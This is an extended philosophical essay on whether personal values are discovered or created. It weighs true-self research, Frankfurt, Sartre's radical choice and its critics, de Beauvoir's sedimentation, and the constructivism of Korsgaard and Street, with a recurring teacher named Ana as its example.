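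Sheldon and Elliot's main paper is *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999). The database's entry *Sheldon & Elliot (1999)* describes one of its samples, in which 169 American students answered questionnaires at five points over three months. Another entry describes a sample of 73 students who answered questionnaires eleven times. The paper reports that students with more self-concordant goals put more sustained effort into them, and so were more likely to attain them. It also reports that attaining a goal increased well-being more if the goal was self-concordant, and that the satisfaction of psychological needs accounted for the link between attainment and well-being.

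These results support the claim that some goals suit a person better than others, and that people can partly tell which. They are weaker evidence that the goal suited the person before she adopted it. A student who took up running to please a friend and came to enjoy it within a month would score high on self-concordance, although nobody could have found that enjoyment in her beforehand. A better test would measure people's interests before they chose any goals, then check whether those whose goals matched their interests fared better.

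### The true self that observers see

Many people describe inward discovery in terms of a *true self*, the part of a person that is most fundamentally who they are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested how people decide what belongs to it. Participants read about characters who changed, for instance from neglecting their children to caring for them or the reverse, and chose whether the change came from the character's true self, the "surface self" (things learned from society or other people), or neither. They were more likely to credit the true self with changes for the better than with changes for the worse.

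Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. Participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four bad ones. The tendency to favor good changes was limited and varied between stories. When a boss changed, participants attributed the bad change to the true self more often than the good one.

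In the other study, the characters moved towards positions associated with liberals or conservatives. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how far a true self that had always been there had now emerged in the character.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Observers tend to treat whatever they approve of in a person as part of that person's true self. If Ana leaves her firm to teach, friends who admire teachers will probably say that she found herself, while her former partners may say that she lost her way. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a similar asymmetry in judgements about what a person values, so the problem extends beyond talk of true selves.

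Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, or "a hopeful phantasm". What people put in it depends on their own values, and they keep believing in it against all the evidence, for example by insisting that a thoroughly nasty person is good deep down. The researchers also cite evidence that people see even rock bands and conferences as keeping more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. This suggests a general habit of thinking about essences rather than a special insight into persons.

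These experiments concern strangers in short stories, but the bias extends to people's views of themselves, so it discredits more than outsiders' judgements. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 82.8 out of 100 for moral goodness, compared with 71.8 for the average person's. Christy (2016) found that thinking about immoral behaviour lowered people's sense of knowing themselves. That is odd if the sense tracks knowledge, since someone who remembers telling a cruel lie has, if anything, more information about what they are like.

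A better reply for Frankfurt's defenders is that his view doesn't depend on a true self of this kind. He does say that love defines what a person most essentially is, but the love needn't be admirable, and it shows in what the person can and can't bring themselves to do. Ana might discover, to her embarrassment, that she cares more about winning arguments than about her pupils. Even if people are biased when they judge what someone cares about, that doesn't show that there is no fact about it.

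The defender could even use the finding as support, arguing that if people place in the true self whatever they value, then what Ana places in hers should be some guide to *her* values. This is partly right, but people can approve of things, like the Icelandic sagas, without caring about them. The experiments therefore don't rule out an inner fact about what Ana values, but they weaken one common way of detecting it. Her feeling that teaching is "the real me" is weaker evidence of that fact than it seems, and the letter she couldn't send is rather stronger evidence.

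### Attachments formed under oppression

The objection about compulsion has a harder version. Suppose Clara's family taught her that a good wife has no ambitions of her own, and punished her whenever she showed any. At forty she devotes herself to serving her husband and can't imagine wanting anything else. Unlike the hand-washer, she isn't struggling against her attachment, so Frankfurt's test counts it as love.

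Frankfurt's lectures do not discuss oppression, but they imply that Clara's history doesn't disqualify her devotion if she is wholehearted, because he thinks that identifying with an attitude makes it a person's own whatever caused it. On his view, she could still be wrong about it. She may misunderstand her husband, or not have noticed that her life frustrates other things she can't help caring about, such as avoiding endless boredom. Frankfurt also says that his theory could easily include what people *would* care about if they were properly acquainted with it, which matters for someone who has never been allowed to try anything else.

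But Clara might learn all this and remain devoted. Frankfurt would then have to say that serving her husband is one of her values. That is defensible, because calling something a person's value doesn't imply that it is good for her or that her parents treated her justly. His further claim that wholehearted love has *legitimate* authority over a person is harder to accept. He compares this authority to a government's, which can come only from the will of the governed. But consent does much less to legitimate a government that produced it by indoctrination, however sincere the citizens are.

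Rogers could say that Clara took over her parents' judgements, lost touch with her own reactions, and has unmet needs. His account gives her a standard outside her present attitudes, but it also lets other people tell her that she doesn't know what she values. The true-self experiments are a reason to be wary of such claims, since people may blame her upbringing only because they disapprove of the result. Ana also learned from other people to love teaching, and hardly anyone would hold that against her. Better evidence would come from Clara's own life, for instance whether her devotion lasted through a year in which she had her own money, work she was good at, and friends who lived differently.

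## Creating values by choosing, and the charge that such choices are groundless

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) says that people invent their values by choosing, and that nothing tells them beforehand what to choose. On his view, someone who searches Clara's life for evidence of what she really values has nothing to find. Philosophers use the term *radical choice* for a choice between ways of living that rests on no prior standard or value.

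### From no God to no given values

Sartre begins with the example of a paper-knife, whose maker knows what it is for before making it. Its *essence* (its definition and purpose) therefore comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator think of human beings in the same way. Sartre says that eighteenth-century atheists gave up the creator but kept the idea of a human nature that every person exemplifies. He rejects both, arguing that if nobody designed human beings, each person first exists and only later becomes something definite through what they do.

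Sartre draws a similar conclusion about values. He says that around 1880 some French professors wanted a secular morality in which honesty and bringing up one's children would stay obligatory. Sartre thinks they underestimated what giving up God would change. He argues that without a perfect mind to think it, no good exists before people choose.

Neither step is very strong as it stands. A robust realist thinks that value, like shape, doesn't need a mind to think it, and Sartre gives no argument against that. The lack of a designer also doesn't show that people have no common needs. Nobody designed foxes, but some diets are bad for them. Sartre even says at the end of the lecture that God's existence would make no difference to his view.

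Sartre's better argument is about interpretation. When an angel tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, Abraham has to decide whether the voice really is an angel's. Sartre also describes a Jesuit he met while a prisoner, who had lost his father, had a love affair end badly and failed a military examination. The man took all this as a sign that God wanted him to enter religious life, though he could equally have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary. So even people who believe in signs must decide for themselves what the signs mean. But a doctor also has to interpret an X-ray, and doing so doesn't create the fracture, so Sartre needs a case in which there is no correct interpretation to find.

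### The pupil who had to choose

During the war, one of Sartre's pupils came to him for advice. The pupil's father had quarrelled with his mother and was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. He could stay with her, which would certainly help one person, or leave for England to join the Free French. He might then help a whole nation, but he might also get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

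Sartre argues that no doctrine can settle whether his pupil should stay with his mother or go to fight. Under Christian doctrine, the pupil should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but the doctrine doesn't specify which road is harder or whether his neighbour is his mother or the soldier. Under Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and never as means. But he risks treating those who fight on his behalf as means if he stays, and his mother as a means if he goes.

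Advice can't settle the pupil's choice either, because he has to choose an adviser. Some priests supported the Resistance, others collaborated, and others were waiting to see who would win, so by choosing a priest he would more or less choose the answer. Sartre thinks the pupil also knew what Sartre would tell him, which was "You are free, therefore choose". Sartre exaggerates a little, since people sometimes pick an adviser for good judgement and get advice they didn't want. But the pupil would still have to decide whether to take that advice.

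The pupil proposed to trust his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, he would stay. Sartre asks how he could measure this love. A man may say that he loves a friend enough to sacrifice a certain sum of money for him, but he can't prove it until he has done so. Likewise, the pupil can establish that he loves his mother enough to stay only by staying. If he then cites this love as his reason for staying, he is arguing in a circle. Sartre concludes that "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does", so it cannot guide them.

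This argument conflates two claims, that deeds are *evidence* of love and that deeds *make* love what it is. If they are evidence, the pupil already has plenty from years of living with his mother, and he could get more by packing a bag and seeing whether he can leave, as Ana did when she tried to send her letter. If deeds make love what it is, his past deeds have already shaped his love. Relying on his feelings to decide is circular only if the one deed that counts is the one he is now considering. (Psychologists have tested whether choosing something makes people like it more.) Sartre could argue more simply that even if the pupil could measure both feelings exactly, it wouldn't follow that he ought to obey the stronger one.

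### Invention and caprice

Critics took Sartre to mean that it doesn't matter what anyone chooses. He replies by comparing moral choice with making a work of art. Nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, as if it already existed, or calls a Picasso irresponsible. People can still judge the finished picture's coherence and how it relates to what the painter was trying to do. In the same way, the pupil has to invent his own law. Sartre says this isn't caprice, because the pupil is responding to a situation he can't escape, where refusing to choose would also be a choice.

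Sartre's comparison of moral choice to painting is a good one, but it falls well short of showing that people invent all their values. A painter halfway through a picture may have an excellent reason to put red in one corner, given what is already on the canvas. Even before the first brushstroke, the painter has looked at other pictures. This suggests that people extend the values they already have in ways that nothing dictates.

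Sartre adds that whoever chooses for himself chooses for everyone, so a man who marries commits all humanity to monogamy. This fits personal values badly, because Ana can give her life to teaching without thinking that everyone should. Strawson's picture of many conflicting ideals seems closer to how people hold their values.

### Projects that rest on other projects

Sartre says that the wish to marry or join a party usually expresses an earlier and more spontaneous choice. He therefore doesn't think people make their values by conscious decision, though the pupil's case might suggest it. He had developed this theory in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), and Webber (2023) explains it in *Rethinking Existentialism*. Each person has *projects*, pursuits with some value at their core, and these determine what the person experiences as a reason. For example, someone who values fitting in sees a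 "keep off the grass" sign as a reason to picnic elsewhere, while someone who values disobeying authority sees it as a reason to walk straight onto the lawn.

Projects form a hierarchy. Ana might mark essays late at night in order to teach well, and teach well in order to be someone others can rely on. According to a review of an earlier book by Webber in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sartre thinks the deepest project is a *fundamental project*, which is not a version of any other and influences all the rest. Changing a deep project disrupts all those that depend on it, so people are often unwilling to do it. But Sartre thinks that projects last only as long as the person keeps endorsing them, and that in principle the person could change them all in an instant.

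If people have reasons only in light of their projects, it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for a fundamental project. Sartre accepts this. He calls the choice absurd, because all reasons come into being through it. In the earlier book, Webber interpreted Sartre as saying that a person changes their fundamental project purely by chance. The reviewer disagrees, since the failure of one project can motivate a person to choose another.

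### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor argues in *Responsibility for Self* (1976) that the pupil's case shows the opposite of what Sartre wanted it to show. According to Taylor, the pupil has a cruel dilemma only because his mother and his country both have claims on him that he did not create. If he had created these claims by choosing, he could escape the dilemma at any moment by declaring one of the claims dead. He could also give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to get an ice cream, and then decide not to have that dilemma. Taylor makes the same argument in *What is human agency?*, an essay in his *Philosophical Papers*.

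Taylor then removes the war from the example. Suppose a man's mother is ill, he has no competing duty, and he would like a holiday on the Riviera. Clearly he should stay. Taylor asks what it would mean for the judgement "I owe it to her" to come from a radical choice. The man might find himself staying, or saying the words, but then he hasn't chosen anything. He might become increasingly convinced that he owes it to her, but then he is coming to see an obligation. And he can't feel the pull of the obligation while he is choosing, because his choice is supposed to produce it.

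So he can only compare how attractive the options are and afterwards call one of them his duty. Taylor calls someone who only compares attractions a *simple weigher*, and someone who judges some desires and ways of living worthier than others a *strong evaluator*. Defenders of radical choice want people to be strong evaluators, but Taylor thinks their theory implies that everyone is a simple weigher who rationalises. They could reply that a radical choice ignores attractions too. Taylor answers that if the man goes one way without regard to anything desirable about it, he has made an inexplicable movement, not a choice.

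Taylor also thinks that Sartre relies on values nobody chose, such as that the pupil's problem is more important than what to have for lunch, and that it is more honest and courageous to face one's freedom than to hide from it. Philippa Foot, answering a letter from Kenneth Lawrence in *The New York Review of Books* in 1968, found a similar assumption in Sartre's account of anguish, the feeling he thinks must accompany any honest choice. She thinks anguish makes sense if a person might be usurping an authority or might choose wrongly. But if there is no ultimate right or wrong in choosing how to live, she sees nothing to be anguished about, and so concludes that Sartre "implies an authority which he also denies".

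The hierarchy of projects gives Sartre a partial answer. The pupil can't dismiss his mother as he could dismiss an ice cream, because many of his other projects involve her and he would have to rebuild most of his life. But the difficulty remains for the fundamental project. If nothing matters to a person before that choice, nothing can make it momentous. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that *all* of a person's values rest on radical choice.

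### MacIntyre's objection and the defence of Kierkegaard

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related charge against Søren Kierkegaard, the Danish philosopher whom many regard as the first existentialist. Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* contrasts the papers of a rootless young man, called A, with the arguments of Judge William, who recommends a life of marriage, work and duty. MacIntyre thinks that, for Kierkegaard, a person can move from A's *aesthetic* life to the Judge's *ethical* one only by making a "criterionless choice". He objects that a principle adopted for no reason has no authority over the person who adopts it.

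Suppose Ana resolves never to work on Sundays. If she does it for her health, her health gives the rule whatever authority it has. If she does it for no reason, it is hard to say why she should keep to it on the first Sunday she would rather work, since she could drop the rule with as little reason as she had for adopting it.

Kierkegaard's defenders answered in *Kierkegaard After MacIntyre*, a collection edited by John Davenport and Anthony Rudd. Rudd argues that A does have a reason to change, because everyone wants a unified life and A's is a series of unconnected moments. Davenport reads the Judge's "primordial choice" through Frankfurt's idea of identification. On this reading, the motives a person identifies with already exist, so the choice is not made in a void.

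In *Getting the story straight*, Lippitt agrees that MacIntyre misread the book, and points out that the Judge, unlike Sartre, thinks choosing oneself involves accepting oneself. But he doubts Rudd's argument. The Judge counts lives devoted to wealth, glory or a special talent as aesthetic, and such lives can be coherent. The Judge also relies on claims that A has no obvious reason to accept, such as that everyone has a duty to marry, and that someone who chooses wrongly but earnestly will discover the mistake with God's help. According to Balcı (2016), MacIntyre restated his criticisms in a stronger form.

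The defence may well succeed for Kierkegaard, but it grounds the choice in a desire for coherence, existing motives or God. It therefore does not support the view that a groundless choice can create a value.

### Choosing between claims that already exist

Cohen (2008), in *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, defends radical choice. He argues that Taylor begs the question by assuming that a self with lasting commitments exists before the choice, whereas Sartre thinks there is only an ability to choose. This may clear Sartre of contradicting himself, but it makes the pupil's distress harder to understand, since a bare ability to choose would not already care about his mother.

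Cohen's other reply concedes more and is more convincing. He accepts that the pupil chose neither of his two ends. The pupil makes a radical choice only when he rejects one of them. People spend most of their lives among ends they haven't chosen, and only occasionally step back from all of them. On this version, a choice settles how much weight a claim will have in someone's life, but not whether the claim exists. Taylor can accept most of this. He says a radical choice *between* strong evaluations is quite conceivable, and denies only that there could be a radical choice *of* them.

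Cohen admits that such a choice is arbitrary. When the reasons on each side are equally compelling, a person can still *pick*, as shoppers do with identical tins of soup. He thinks picking has some value for the person because it is their own act. A man who intended to wear matching socks is embarrassed to find one brown and one black, whereas a man who had no intention about their colours laughs. This shows that people care whether they do what they meant to do, but not that picking an option makes it more worthwhile, which Cohen doesn't claim.

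This version can also provide a reply to MacIntyre. If the pupil stays, he has a good reason to, because his mother needs him. He lacks only a reason to put her need above the war. MacIntyre's argument works against a principle with nothing in its favour, but here each option has a great deal. Ana is in a similar position if teaching, medicine and music are all worthwhile and she doesn't yet care about one more than the others. She can make teaching her life's work by choosing it, and when she prepares a lesson, her reason will be that the children need to learn, not that she chose teaching.

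Foot would say that even this claims too much. On her view, some things are good morally, others aesthetically and others from the standpoint of self-interest, and people may give weight to any of these. Saying that they thereby create an ultimate value adds nothing. Foot seems right about *worth*, but the choice can still change what Ana *values*, at least if she sticks to it, and so far nothing makes her do so. If she had promised someone that she would teach, that person could hold her to it, but she can release herself from a choice the next morning.

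### How a chosen project takes hold

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, Simone de Beauvoir (1947) agrees with Sartre that desire makes things desirable and that no project has a foundation outside itself. But she argues that to will an end is to commit oneself to go on willing it, and that people show a choice is genuine through patience, courage and fidelity. A past act becomes a mere fact unless the person keeps taking it up again. On this view, Ana made teaching her value by going back to the classroom each September, even when she didn't feel like it, and not on the day she resigned from the firm.

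Webber finds a more detailed theory in de Beauvoir's fiction and in *The Second Sex*, which he describes using his own term, *sedimentation*. The longer people pursue a project, the more it shapes what they notice and feel, and the harder it becomes to change. In one of her early stories, a teacher called Chantal rejects her strict Catholic upbringing and tries to treat her students as equals. But she is annoyed when a student treats her as an equal, and disgusted when another badly needs her help with something that violates her old values. Chantal sincerely endorses her new values, but they are not yet fully hers. They could become so if she kept acting on them and ignored her irritation.

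Webber argues that this explains commitment, which Sartre's early theory left mysterious. In *Being and Nothingness*, a gambler resolves to give up gambling, but the resolution won't stop him from placing a bet at the next opportunity. Most people are committed to staying alive without ever having decided to be. So an explicit decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment. Both cases make sense if commitment builds up through repeated action.

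Sedimentation also explains how societies pass on values. In *The Second Sex*, adults discourage girls from climbing trees and praise them for being pleasing, so the girls tend to keep the aims that win approval and drop the others. By adulthood, these aims have become part of how they see the world. Sartre could not explain this while he thought that projects had no inertia. According to Webber, he changed his mind in "Black Orpheus", his preface to an anthology by Black francophone poets. The poets described an inherited outlook that Sartre could never have found by examining his own experience, and he came to accept that abandoning such an outlook would take sustained effort.

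Webber has to reconstruct much of this from novels and stories, but the theory is plausible and meets part of Taylor's objection. If the pupil has spent nineteen or twenty years becoming a devoted son, he can't end his mother's claim on him simply by declaring it over. The theory doesn't meet MacIntyre's objection, because a project can be hard to give up and still have no authority. Clara's devotion to her husband has had decades to settle, much as *The Second Sex* describes. Webber says he is explaining which reasons people *experience*, not which ones they ought to act on. On the second question, he says, de Beauvoir and Sartre both held that human freedom is objectively valuable. That would give Clara grounds to criticise how her parents treated her, but nobody created the value of freedom by choosing it.

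Sedimentation is also mostly a *causal* kind of creation. Over the years, Chantal's choices lead to a way of seeing and feeling, and this becomes a fact about her that she can overlook or misjudge. She learns something about herself from her annoyance with the student. Frankfurt could accept nearly all of this, since he allows that people can take steps to bring themselves to care about something. Constitutive creation remains only in the moment when a person with good reasons on both sides settles which will come first. Even then, whether the ranking lasts depends on what they do next.

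### Error and bad faith

Sartre says that when someone chooses a purpose clearly and sincerely, nobody can say another purpose would have been preferable. But he still thinks people can be wrong. He calls this error *bad faith*, and in the lecture it means hiding one's own freedom from oneself. People do this when they blame their passions, adopt a theory on which they had no choice, or say that certain values simply impose themselves. Sartre uses the term more broadly in *Being and Nothingness*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Webber distinguishes four senses: a certain attitude towards evidence, self-deception, the belief that people have fixed natures, and the belief that one's own fixed nature lacks some trait that one in fact has. If Ana says "I'm a born teacher", she believes in a fixed nature. If she adds that she has never been competitive, while scheming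 to become head of department, she is also in bad faith in the last sense.

This puts Sartre in direct conflict with Frankfurt, whose example was a mother who finds that she can't abandon her child. Sartre would suspect her of making an excuse. Frankfurt seems closer to the truth, because a mother who says "I couldn't leave him" is rarely trying to escape responsibility, and usually wouldn't want to be able to leave. De Beauvoir's theory allows a compromise in which the mother can't change what she cares about in an afternoon but perhaps could over many years.

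Suppose again that Ana leaves teaching after ten years and says that it never really mattered to her. Sartre can explain this in two ways, even though he thinks we choose our values. He holds that there is no love apart from the deeds of love, so if Ana talked warmly about teaching but neglected her pupils, her claim to love it was false. Or she may have taught to further a deeper project that she didn't admit to, such as being admired. Sartre's example is a person whose project is to prove himself inferior to others, which he can pursue only if he doesn't see that he is doing so. He might need a kind of psychoanalyst to uncover it. So people who create their values by choosing can still be badly mistaken about what they have chosen.

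On Sartre's view, Ana can't choose lucidly and freely and still devote herself to something that wasn't worth it. De Beauvoir acknowledges that error looks impossible if the moral world is whatever people genuinely will. She answers that people can fail to will anything genuinely. Out of laziness, cowardice or impatience, they undermine their projects even as they form them, or they lose themselves in some cause as though its value had nothing to do with them. These are real failings, but they concern *how* people hold their values. A realist would add that someone could avoid them all and still give forty patient, courageous years to a worthless cause.

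It is also unclear why bad faith should matter so much. Sartre says he is pointing out an error, not passing a moral judgement, but then someone who doesn't mind being in error has no reason to stop. He adds that it is inconsistent to value anything while denying value to freedom, the source of all values. Webber replies that a person need not value consistency. He suggests instead that people in bad faith pursue impossible aims in their relationships, which frustrates other things they care about. The reviewer thinks this gives them a reason to abandon bad faith but not to choose authenticity, since they could devote themselves to pleasure. Webber's suggestion is still the most promising of these, because it appeals to what the person already values. If Ana has hidden from herself that she teaches to be admired, she has good reason to find out, since she may be about to spend another ten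 years in a job that brings her little admiration.

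## Constructivism, on which the attitude of valuing confers value

*Constructivists* think that all reasons depend on a person's values. If Ana has good reason to find out why she teaches, for example, that reason comes from other things she values, such as not wasting another ten years. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), the core idea of constructivism is that people's practical commitments make statements about reasons and values true. Value therefore depends on valuing, but not on any single act of choice, and people can be wrong about what is valuable.

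Constructivists think that a person's values can contain errors even though the person's own attitudes create them. Similarly, a novelist can invent every fact in a detective story and still discover that the butler couldn't have run for the train on page 200 because she broke his leg on page 40. She can change either page, but she can't make the two consistent just by deciding that they are. Constructivists call all of a person's judgements about what is worth doing or caring about that person's *practical standpoint*. On their view, each person's standpoint determines that person's reasons, whereas on the sentimentalist view, what is funny depends on a capacity that humans share.

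Kantian constructivists think that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain values, while Humean constructivists think that people's values could differ without limit.

### Korsgaard's regress

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard finds the Kantian version in Immanuel Kant's own writings. Her argument, which she first published in 1986 and which Korsgaard (2021) restates in *Valuing Our Humanity*, starts from an ordinary decision and works backwards:

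1. A rational person can't decide to pursue something without taking it to be good. So when Ana decides to teach, she takes teaching to be good.
2. Most of the things people pursue are simply things they are inclined towards, and an inclination doesn't give its object any value in itself.
3. So something else must explain why Ana takes teaching to be good. The explanation is that she treats her own rational choice as able to confer value on what she chooses.
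4. This ability doesn't depend on any further condition, so the search stops there. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything is rational nature".
5. Ana must therefore value this ability, which Kant calls *humanity*, and she must value it in other people too.

A realist would object before the third step that if Ana says teaching is good because children need to learn to read, she has explained its goodness without mentioning her choice. Korsgaard rejects the kind of realism behind this objection, but she also doesn't think that wanting something is enough to make it good. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, she contrasts her "rationalist" account with both subjectivism and G. E. Moore's view that goodness is an objective property.

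*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1992) contains a version that fits personal values better. People can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons. They get these from *practical identities*, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a teacher or a sister. Ana could stop being a teacher, so she can ask what is valuable about that identity. As *Valuing humanity* reconstructs the argument, she can see value in it only because it gives her reasons and values to live by. But this would hardly recommend it to her unless she thought her life as someone who acts on reasons was valuable, and to think that is to value her humanity.

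Ana need never have had this thought. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, explains that the argument concerns what purposeful action presupposes, not what an agent consciously thinks. If the argument works, Ana makes teaching valuable by living as a teacher, but she can't make just anything valuable. For example, she couldn't make humiliating her pupils valuable, because acting at all commits her to valuing humanity.

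### Does the source of value have to be valuable?

Rae Langton objects that something can confer value without having any. Erkan gives the example of an artist, who can paint a canvas blue without being blue. A registrar is a closer parallel, because an unmarried registrar can make two people married by pronouncing them married.

Langton also finds it paradoxical to say that people have value in themselves because they, or others, confer it on them. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) begins with Maria von Herbert, a student of Kant's work who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. She described a vast emptiness inside her and all around her, and Langton remarks that she valued neither other things nor herself. If people have value because they value themselves, it is hard to see how Maria had any.

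Korsgaard no longer relies on the principle that a source of value must be valuable. She now argues that people value different kinds of things in different ways, and that the normal way to value a person is to treat what they choose or care about as mattering. If you sit through a long opera only because your friend loves it, you show that you value your friend. If you pursue something only because *you* care about it, you treat yourself the same way, and so show that you value yourself.

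Constructivism fits Maria's letters better than one might expect. She begged Kant for something to relieve the emptiness, so her distress still mattered to her. But it fits Ana less well, since she would say she teaches because the children need to learn, not because teaching happens to interest her.

The reply also shows only that people value themselves, not that they are valuable. Korsgaard can accept this, because she has come to think that valuing comes before value and that all value is conferred. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (Korsgaard, 2025), she says that goodness is a relation, so nothing is good unless it is good for someone. This view makes it harder to see why Ana should value anyone's humanity besides her own. Paul Guyer, whom Erkan discusses, argues that the power to set ends gives no one a reason to respect other people's ends, unless one already assumes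 that rational agents obey the moral law. Korsgaard's argument therefore works best as an account of what each person is committed to in pursuing their own life.

### Street's definition

Sharon Street, the leading Humean constructivist, doesn't claim that every agent must value humanity. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that a constructivist theory should start from the practical standpoint rather than from some procedure for reaching agreement. Her definition of a reason is:

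*X is a reason for A to do Y if, and because, the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other normative judgements.*

"Because" makes this a claim about constitution. The reason doesn't exist beforehand for A's judgements to detect.

Scrutiny, in this sense, is a matter of what follows from A's other judgements together with the facts, whether or not A works it out. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, reconstructs this with the example of a trip to Rome. Street thinks nobody could judge, in full awareness, that they have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that they have no reason to fly. Someone who *said* all this would be failing to judge that they had reason to go, rather than reasoning badly about Rome, just as someone with no children isn't a parent. Street extends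 the point to people who don't know the relevant facts. If flying is the only way to get there, a person who judges that they must go has a reason to fly, even if they have never heard of aeroplanes.

Street also imagines two simple organisms, an example described in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025). One values only its survival and the other values only its death. When they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison. Neither is mistaken in its basic value, because a creature can discover that one of its values is wrong only by judging it against its other values, and these organisms have just one each.

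Street equates valuing something with judging that there is reason to favour it. This is too simple, as the case of the Icelandic sagas showed. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, suggests that a person's standpoint should include only judgements about things the person actually values. With that change, Ana's old belief that teaching was a fine vocation would not have given her a reason to teach while she cared nothing for it.

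Street's main argument for her view is based on evolution. As Guardo presents it, natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, people's values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. If selection did lead people towards such truths, knowing them must have helped our ancestors reproduce. But it is simpler to suppose that caring about one's children, for example, helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not it was independently good. Street concludes that realists should give up either realism or most of their confidence about what matters. Guardo points out that scepticism could be unattractive and still be true, so the argument challenges realists without refuting them.

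### How Ana could discover an error

Suppose that after six years at the school Ana makes four judgements about her free hours:

1. She has most reason to spend them helping pupils to think for themselves.
2. Pupils who are struggling have first claim on her help.
3. Other people's admiration is no reason to spend time on anything.
4. She has most reason to spend her free hours coaching the debating team.

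She is sincere about all four, and would say that the debating team is one of the things that matter most to her.

To test the fourth judgement, we hold the other three fixed and add the facts. The team consists of six of the most able pupils in the school, who memorise speeches that Ana writes for them. They win trophies, which impress the parents. By the first judgement, coaching is a poor use of her time, because reciting her arguments doesn't teach anyone to think. By the second, she is helping the wrong pupils. The trophies bring her admiration, but by the third judgement that is no reason to continue. Nothing else she values supports the coaching, and two of her judgements count against it, so the fourth judgement fails.

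The judgement would have passed if the team had been made up of struggling pupils who wrote their own speeches, because the first two judgements would then have supported it. It might also have passed if Ana had cared about winning for its own sake. Her attitudes set the standard, but the judgement failed to meet that standard before she noticed, and a colleague who knew her well could have noticed first.

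Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, distinguishes several ways of making such a mistake. Ana might have wrongly believed that memorising speeches taught her pupils to argue. Or she might have known that it didn't, but never connected this with what she thought her free hours were for. Hopster also includes failures of imagination. If Ana values being open to new possibilities, she may be wrong by her own standards not to have considered starting a reading group.

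Ana could also question one of the other three judgements. Perhaps admiration matters more than she likes to admit. Mitchell-Yellin compares this kind of reflection to Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Ana can examine any of her values, but only by relying on other values that she isn't questioning at the time.

Constructivism differs from Sartre's view mainly in holding that people's existing values limit what they can make right by choosing it, whereas radical choice rests on no prior standard. If Sartre's pupil loves his mother and hates the occupation, he can't give himself most reason to become an informer just by choosing to, because almost everything he cares about counts against it. His other values may also favour either staying with his mother or leaving for England. If they favour staying, he could choose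 England wholeheartedly and still be wrong. If they favour neither, he can't choose wrongly between the two, but his values have still narrowed his options to those two.

The pupil's choice may then change his standpoint. Michael Bratman, whose argument Mitchell-Yellin discusses, thinks the pupil could commit himself to the Free French without judging that anyone else in his position should do the same, and that this commitment would shape his later reasoning. Mitchell-Yellin replies that Street can allow for this, because valuing a way of life doesn't involve thinking that others are mistaken not to choose it. On either account, a choice can add to a person's standpoint, but the rest of that standpoint still bears on whether to keep the addition.

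### The perfectly coherent Caligula

Street's view implies that a person with monstrous values might not be mistaken. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the relevant facts, has thought everything through and still judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. If that judgement withstands scrutiny in light of his other values, Street has to say it is correct.

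She accepts this, but thinks people imagine the case badly. The historical Caligula was probably not coherent, and anyone who met the description would seem like "an interesting visitor from another planet". Hopster adds that such a Caligula must fully understand the pain he causes, foresee how others will respond, and be able to think of many other ways to have fun. Everyone else could still have excellent reasons to stop him.

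Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows how hard it is to imagine a coherent eccentric. The man would happily choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over slight discomfort on Monday. In one version of the case, his preferences change at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) repeats Street's point that in this version he bitterly regrets his choice when Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict.

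Hopster also cites experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), in which people were more relativist about moral disagreements when the parties came from more alien cultures, including extraterrestrial ones. This suggests that ordinary thinking may not commit people to saying that Caligula is mistaken. But nobody in those experiments judged the case of a coherent Caligula, and most people's objection to torture has nothing to do with whether the torturer's values are coherent. This is a problem for Street's view as an account of morality.

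The problem is much less serious for personal ideals. Suppose a man spends forty years collecting bus tickets, harms nobody, knows what else he could have done and would do it all again. It isn't obviously wrong to say that his reasons depend on what he cares about and that he made no mistake, though a realist might say that he wasted his life.

### Why care about being an agent?

Korsgaard and Street both appeal to what acting or valuing essentially involves. In 2006, David Enoch asked why anyone should care about that. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate their opponent may not really be playing chess, but this gives them no reason to play chess. Similarly, a person told that agents must value humanity could ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent but without the aims that agency requires.

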